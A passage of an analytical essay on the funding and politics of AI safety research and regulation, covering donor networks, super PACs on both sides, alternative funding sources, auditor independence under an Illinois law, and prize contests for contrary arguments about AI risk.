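Critics have a better case with Humans First, a group that asks conservatives to support AI regulation. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the group grew out of a Center for AI Safety project, and traces its early funding to Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 Humans First held a meeting in New York for people from the left and the right. A month later it described itself as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", led by Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021.

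In May more than 60 of Trump's supporters signed the group's letter asking him to have the most powerful AI models tested and approved before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) names Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, as one of them. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes the newsletter The Dossier, accused the group of repackaging the same product.

Kremer replied that Moskovitz hadn't given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, that Humans First was already separate when she joined, and that it had taken no money from him. She and Bannon are well known and have their own followers, and nobody has shown that a donor wrote their letter. But a conservative who read the word "grassroots" might have trusted the letter less after learning where the group came from. Humans First could settle much of the argument by publishing who has funded it since it separated.

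The Washington Examiner also repeats a claim by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative campaign group, that effective altruists spent $5.9 billion over six years, and presents this as money for shaping the AI debate. The total must include much other spending, because it is more than ten times what the main AI safety grantmakers gave in 2025, and they gave much less in earlier years.

### The campaign against AI regulation

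Opponents of strict AI rules have their own network. Its main organisation is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but must name its donors). Its donors include the venture capital firm a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Lonsdale and the investor Ron Conway gave to affiliated super PACs. Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a non-profit that can keep its other donors secret.

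These groups share funders and beliefs, and they do much of their work openly. But voters can't learn everything from their donors' names. The Brockmans give personally, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the elections. Perplexity, an AI company that can't legally spend on elections because it has government contracts, gave $100,000 through a separate company called Perplex AI.

Lorenz and Johnston make a more serious accusation in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, which links Leading the Future to fake accounts on X that mocked its opponents. One of them, "Doomers are dumb", appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed to incorporate. In October, around the time Build American AI began campaigning in public, the account switched from general jokes to AI. It argued constantly with "Jonathan Doomer", supposedly a man who had quit his job to warn people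 about AI. Both accounts had started posting about AI on the same day.

If one organisation ran both accounts, this was an extreme form of covert coordination, because the organisation invented its own opponent. The dates alone don't prove that one did, just as the 18 minutes before Coxon's post don't prove a plot. A contract, a payment or shared login details would be much stronger evidence. Tyler Johnston, who co-wrote the article, runs the Midas Project. OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, so he has a reason to dislike a group that OpenAI's president funds.

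Trump's allies also attacked effective altruism from several directions within about two weeks in September. People close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that they saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. This is more direct evidence of a shared political strategy than anything in the Stanford Review's article, but most of the campaign was public. Only the memo on effective altruism and the brief on Amodei circulated privately, until reporters saw them.

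### Public First Action and the money on each side

The main political group on the safety side is Public First Action, a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. It funds three super PACs: Public First; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, on condition that the money wouldn't be used to influence federal elections.

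By about April, Public First Action had nevertheless passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Transformer concluded that this money must have come from other donors, whose names are not public. That conclusion also corrects the Stanford Review, which traced the Jobs and Democracy PAC's money to Anthropic.

Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue but refused to comment on its donors, and it was fairly criticised for this. The safety side was less open here than Leading the Future, which raised its election money from named donors. The criticism came from a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, and this is some evidence against the claim that a disciplined network protects its members.

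Six people, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, had also given directly to the three super PACs. The largest of these gifts was $500,000 from Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley. He said he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending and that hiding some donors behind a non-profit seemed "pretty standard".

| Group | Amount | Date | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
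| Leading the Future | $125 million raised or pledged | 2025 | Mostly a16z and the Brockmans |
| Build American AI | $10 million advertising campaign | Announced in November 2025 | Leading the Future and probably undisclosed donors |
| Public First Action | $20 million, not for federal elections | February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Public First Action's transfers to its super PACs | At least $5.5 million | By about April 2026 | Undisclosed donors |
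| Direct gifts to those super PACs | Between $500,000 and $3 million | By about April 2026 | Six named people |

The $3 million is an upper limit, since none of the six gave more than Cohen. Leading the Future's total was more than four times all the money listed for the safety side, and about 15 to 20 times what the safety side's super PACs had received. However, Leading the Future's total includes pledges and some money for other purposes.

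Michael had warned in September about how much effective altruists were spending on politics, but early in the campaign their opponents had far more money. These figures stop about seven months before the November 2026 elections. Super PACs usually spend most heavily in the final months, so the gap could have widened or closed by election day.

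## Other ways to pay for the work, and rules to protect its independence

Donors' money may bias AI risk research, but other sources of money have their own biases, and for years few other funders were willing to pay for the work. Defenders of donor funding rely on both points.

Markets tend not to pay for the work because much of it is a public good: people benefit from it whether or not they pay. Suppose a method for detecting deceptive AI would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $3 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $15 million, but no company would spend $10 million to gain $3 million, and each would rather wait for the others to pay.

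DARPA, the American military's research agency, made a similar argument in *AI Forge* (2026), the guide to a new research programme. The agency said that private industry neglects the reliability problems that matter most for national security because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff.

The safety research that AI companies publish fits this argument. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful. Only one was about building simple examples of AI deception to study. None was about dangers from AI systems interacting with each other, or about controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

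The companies may have done more of this research than they published, and the count is now two years old. In 2026 Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences and others in offering up to $10 million for research on interacting AI systems.

Companies have also tried to share the cost. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, set up a safety fund of more than $10 million in October 2023. Manifund reports that the fund has named no new recipients since December 2025 and appears to be winding down. Nvidia recently promised British researchers five years of computing power, which it values at $250 million.

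Critics can still object that late or missing public money doesn't make private money accountable. British taxpayers who dislike how their government funds AI research can complain to their MP and vote for another party, but nobody can vote out Moskovitz or Tallinn. American donors can also often claim a tax deduction, so the public helps pay for donations it can't influence. A few donors had to choose what to fund in 2015 because there were no other funders, but that doesn't explain why a few donors should still decide how to spend more than $1 billion in 2026.

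Defenders of donor funding can answer that governments have their own reasons to dislike some findings. In September 2026, when the White House was attacking effective altruism, a group that depended on federal grants would have been in a weak position to reply. This comparison is a good answer to people who think donors should have stayed out of the field, but it does little to answer those who want donors to explain their decisions.

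### Comparing the sources of money

| Source | Who decides | What secures renewal | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | The donor or a grantmaker | The confidence of a few people | Towards the donor's opinions |
| Governments | Officials and their advisers | Political support | Towards national priorities |
| Universities | Departments and outside research funders | Publications, except for staff with permanent posts | Towards new results that journals will publish |
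| Company-paid audits | The company under audit | The company hiring the auditor again | Towards a favourable report |
| Compulsory levy on AI companies | A public board | The law staying in force | Towards avoiding a fight with industry or legislators |
| Endowment | The organisation's own trustees | Nothing, as long as the investments last | Towards the organisation's existing views |
| Foundations with other priorities | Foundation staff | A good fit with the foundation's causes | Towards harms that AI already causes |

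Government programmes aren't always independent of companies and donors. Britain's Alignment Project divided £27 million among more than 60 projects in its first round. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this, or about a fifth. The project's advisory board includes the head of Redwood Research and a researcher at Google DeepMind. Having several backers makes it harder for any one of them to control the results, but a researcher who wanted to avoid both company and donor influence would need another source of funding.

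Public money can also stop suddenly. In February 2026 the government announced that a second round of *The Alignment Project*, run by the UK AI Security Institute, would open that summer. The institute now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation (NSF), pays for university research on understanding and controlling AI models and making them resistant to attack. NSF's *AI Forge* describes a forum of companies, universities and government bodies that chooses and manages the research. Eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the list of research problems.

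That process is likely to favour questions about making AI reliable enough for the military to use. A researcher who suspects that the military shouldn't use AI at all has less to gain from applying. Only American universities and military academies can apply through the programme's website, AI Forge, so groups such as METR can't lead a project. Awards last 12 months, and the first cycle capped each at $1.5 million. A team that depended on them would have to start looking for its next grant almost immediately.

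**Universities.** A professor with a permanent post can publish an unwelcome result without losing their salary, though students, junior staff and computing still depend on grants. Navaie argues that academic AI research rewards novelty and quick publication, which can lead researchers to neglect rare but extreme risks. Universities can also restrict work for other reasons, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute.

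Ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, created a pooled fund, Humanity AI. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the fund committed $8 million to its first recipients and $10 million to an open call. The recipients work on subjects such as workers' rights, journalism and civil liberties, and none of the published descriptions mentions an AI catastrophe. These foundations have no obvious stake in keeping alarm about catastrophe going, but they have little reason to pay anyone to find out whether it is justified.

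A government could charge AI companies a **compulsory levy** and have a public board distribute the money. This would be safer than relying on voluntary company gifts, because a company that disliked a report couldn't withhold its share. But if the levy were a percentage of sales, the board's budget would grow with the industry, giving the board a reason to oppose rules that slowed the industry. A fixed fee would avoid that problem.

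The Ford Foundation has an endowment of $16 billion. If it spends 5% a year, it can give away $800 million without asking anyone for money. An AI risk organisation with an annual budget of $4 million would need an endowment of $80 million to fund itself the same way. It could then publish whatever it liked, but nobody could make it close if its work became useless. It would also have to avoid AI shares, or its income would still depend on the companies it studied.

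### When companies pay their own auditors

Credit-rating agencies show the risk of letting people pay for judgements on themselves. A bank that wants to sell bonds pays an agency to rate how likely investors are to get their money back. Before the financial crisis of 2008, a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could take its business to another. The main agencies gave their top rating to thousands of investments built from risky mortgages, then had to downgrade many of them. Payment was only part of the problem, because the agencies also used poor models and underestimated how far house prices could fall.

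Letting a bank hear rating agencies' opinions before hiring one can bias ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose an investment doesn't deserve the top rating, and each of three agencies has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly giving it that rating. If the bank asks all three and hires the one with the most favourable opinion, the chance of a top rating is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

Illinois has passed a law that offers some protection against this. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), from 2028 the largest developers of advanced AI must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are obeying the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

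The developer still chooses the auditor, so an auditor that collects its full $2 million fee for a critical report can lose the same amount the next year if the developer hires someone else. The ban on financial interests may also not cover donations to the auditor from the developer's employees.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an auditor has been lenient. The developer need only publish a "high-level summary" of the report, within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted version. The developer must keep that version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, so a court might be able to obtain it after an accident.

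The law would be stronger if a state agency assigned the auditors and paid them from a fee on developers. An auditor would then have no reason to please the developer, though it might want to please the agency.

Another approach is to embed outside evaluators in a company, where they can examine unreleased models and internal records. Anthropic has said it will accept embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals do. These evaluators should notice more than an auditor who visits once a year, but the company can still decide what they see and end the arrangement. They may also become friends with the people whose work they check. An agreement would protect them better if it guaranteed access for a fixed period, even after a critical report, and let them publish without the company's approval.

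A third method, which Tallinn is helping to pay for, is for AI companies to inspect one another's security under independent supervision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting such inspections. A rival has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. It also has a reason to exaggerate them or steal secrets, so the inspections would depend heavily on the supervisor.

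### Safeguards in how donors give

**Disclosure** makes it harder to present a funder's opinion as independent. It doesn't reduce the recipient's need for the money, and it couldn't show whether Karnofsky's family ties had affected Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. It also has to be complete. Coefficient Giving announced its $160 million grant to Resolution in July 2026, but Manifund couldn't find it in the public grants database months later.

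**Separating the donor from the grant decision** gives applicants less reason to say what the donor wants to hear. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process partly does this, but the donor still picks the evaluators, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to please the donor.

**Long general-support grants**, such as BlueDot's three-year grant, weaken the pressure to produce something impressive before the next application. The pressure returns as the grant runs out, and in the meantime the funder has less power to stop bad work. A funder could promise a smaller final grant to any recipient it decides not to renew. For an organisation that spends $4 million a year, $2 million would pay for six months to find other money or close properly.

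An organisation with several funders risks less by offending one of them. Coefficient Giving claimed in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it could typically offer outside donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as the next grant Good Ventures would make in AI safety, partly because Good Ventures was not well placed to support some good work. Coefficient Giving was trying to recruit donors, so it had a reason to make the offer sound attractive. But if the claim is roughly right, a single donor's limits were leaving some of the field's best projects without money.

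The number of funders can also fall. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, and its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. Some of them plan to keep making grants elsewhere, but their former applicants must now persuade different institutions.

**A stated condition for closing down** is meant to guard against goal displacement. An organisation could promise, for example, to close if independent testers found by 2032 that its methods didn't work on the latest models. Staff would still have a reason to reinterpret the condition as the date approached, so someone else should decide whether it had been met.

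The Long-Term Future Fund is a partial example, because it closed and chose to spend its remaining money, about $3.7 million, although no published condition required it to. It set aside $2.8 million mostly for existing applicants and $0.9 million for its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which needed donors of its own.

### Safeguards in how researchers work

Registering a study in advance exposes results that go unpublished and makes it harder for researchers to change the question or the analysis to get a more alarming answer. Researchers can still choose questions that are likely to produce alarm, or run other studies without registering them.

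Navaie's work on alignment papers shows how publicly registering a study plan helps readers. He planned to examine at least 30 papers, with a second person checking the coding, and then published results for only ten that he had coded alone. He acknowledged that these results were preliminary, but readers could also see this from the plan, and they can use it to check whether the full study follows.

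In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree choose a test together and say beforehand what each would conclude from the possible results, so neither side can easily dismiss the test afterwards. Jason Schukraft of Open Philanthropy said in 2023 that he was working on such a project with people who disagreed with his colleagues about AI risk. He hoped they would agree on which future developments ought to change their minds. The organiser still chooses the opponents, and could choose weak ones or people who depend on the same donor.

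### Prizes for contrary arguments

A funder can offer a prize for arguments that it is wrong. FTX's Future Fund offered the largest such prize in September 2022. Its staff wrote in the announcement that their interest in AI depended on difficult judgements that others hadn't examined enough, and that "all of this AI stuff" might be "a misguided sideshow".

The probabilities came from Nick Beckstead, who by then worked at the fund. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here meant roughly AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

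| Question | Beckstead's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or a similar disaster from losing control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No such prize |

The rules for the first question made it somewhat easier to win with a reassuring argument. Moving the estimate from 15% to 7% divides the odds of disaster by about 2.3, whereas moving it to 35% multiplies them by about 3.1. The difference was greater for the top prize of $1.5 million, where an entrant had to divide the odds by about 5.7 or multiply them by 17, so winning by raising the estimate took much stronger evidence than winning by lowering it.

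The fund would also pay $200,000 for the best critique of its position on any question, even if the critique changed nobody's mind there. Entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake, so a panel of superforecasters could award further prizes to entries the fund had wrongly passed over.

FTX went bankrupt about six weeks before the deadline, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Even entrants who had gone against the common view of AI risk had depended on a single donor.

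Open Philanthropy (2023) started a smaller contest the following March and allowed people to submit work they had begun for the Future Fund. It offered $225,000 for essays on when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) explained in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that anonymous Open Philanthropy employees would judge the entries. Two thirds of the score depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the ideas. The judges' own estimates of the chance of catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to 50%.

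Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners from 135 entries.

| Winner | Prize | Subject or main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Financial markets don't expect advanced AI in the next 30 years |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun efforts to keep it safe |
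| David Wheaton | $37,500 | AI is less than 1% likely, by default, to hide its real goals from its developers |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Using comparable past events to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | How uncertainty about each number affects forecasts of AI risk |

At least four of the six argued for less concern than many people in the field felt. Open Philanthropy also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which produced the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. The institute didn't lose support by publishing them, since Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million for its future research.

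The contest seems to have changed the funder's view very little. Schukraft said afterwards that the winning essays hadn't moved the judges much. He said the winners were bound to be more sceptical than the judges, because the contest sought challenges to the judges' beliefs. Some readers were upset that the choice of winners made Open Philanthropy look less worried about AI. Others asked which arguments had changed anyone's estimate, but the announcement of the winners included no figures.

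The judges may have read good criticism and reasonably found it unconvincing, or they may have been too attached to their views to give it enough weight. The philosopher David Thorstad had warned of the second when the contest opened. He wanted a broader panel and argued that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally appoint only one or two of its own people as judges. Schukraft shared his concern about groupthink but answered that the aim was to change Open Philanthropy's thinking, which outside judges couldn't easily represent.

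Both had a point, because an outside panel can judge whether an argument is good, but only the funder knows whether it changed a grant. A better contest would have both as judges, with separate prizes, and publish the estimates each judge made before and after reading the entries. The Future Fund's panel of superforecasters would have tested part of this design if FTX had not collapsed.

A small prize is a weak incentive, even if it is judged well. Open Philanthropy's contest paid an average of about $1,700 per entry, since most entrants won nothing. A young researcher deciding whether to spend years arguing that AI risk is overstated would care much more about whether the work came with a salary.
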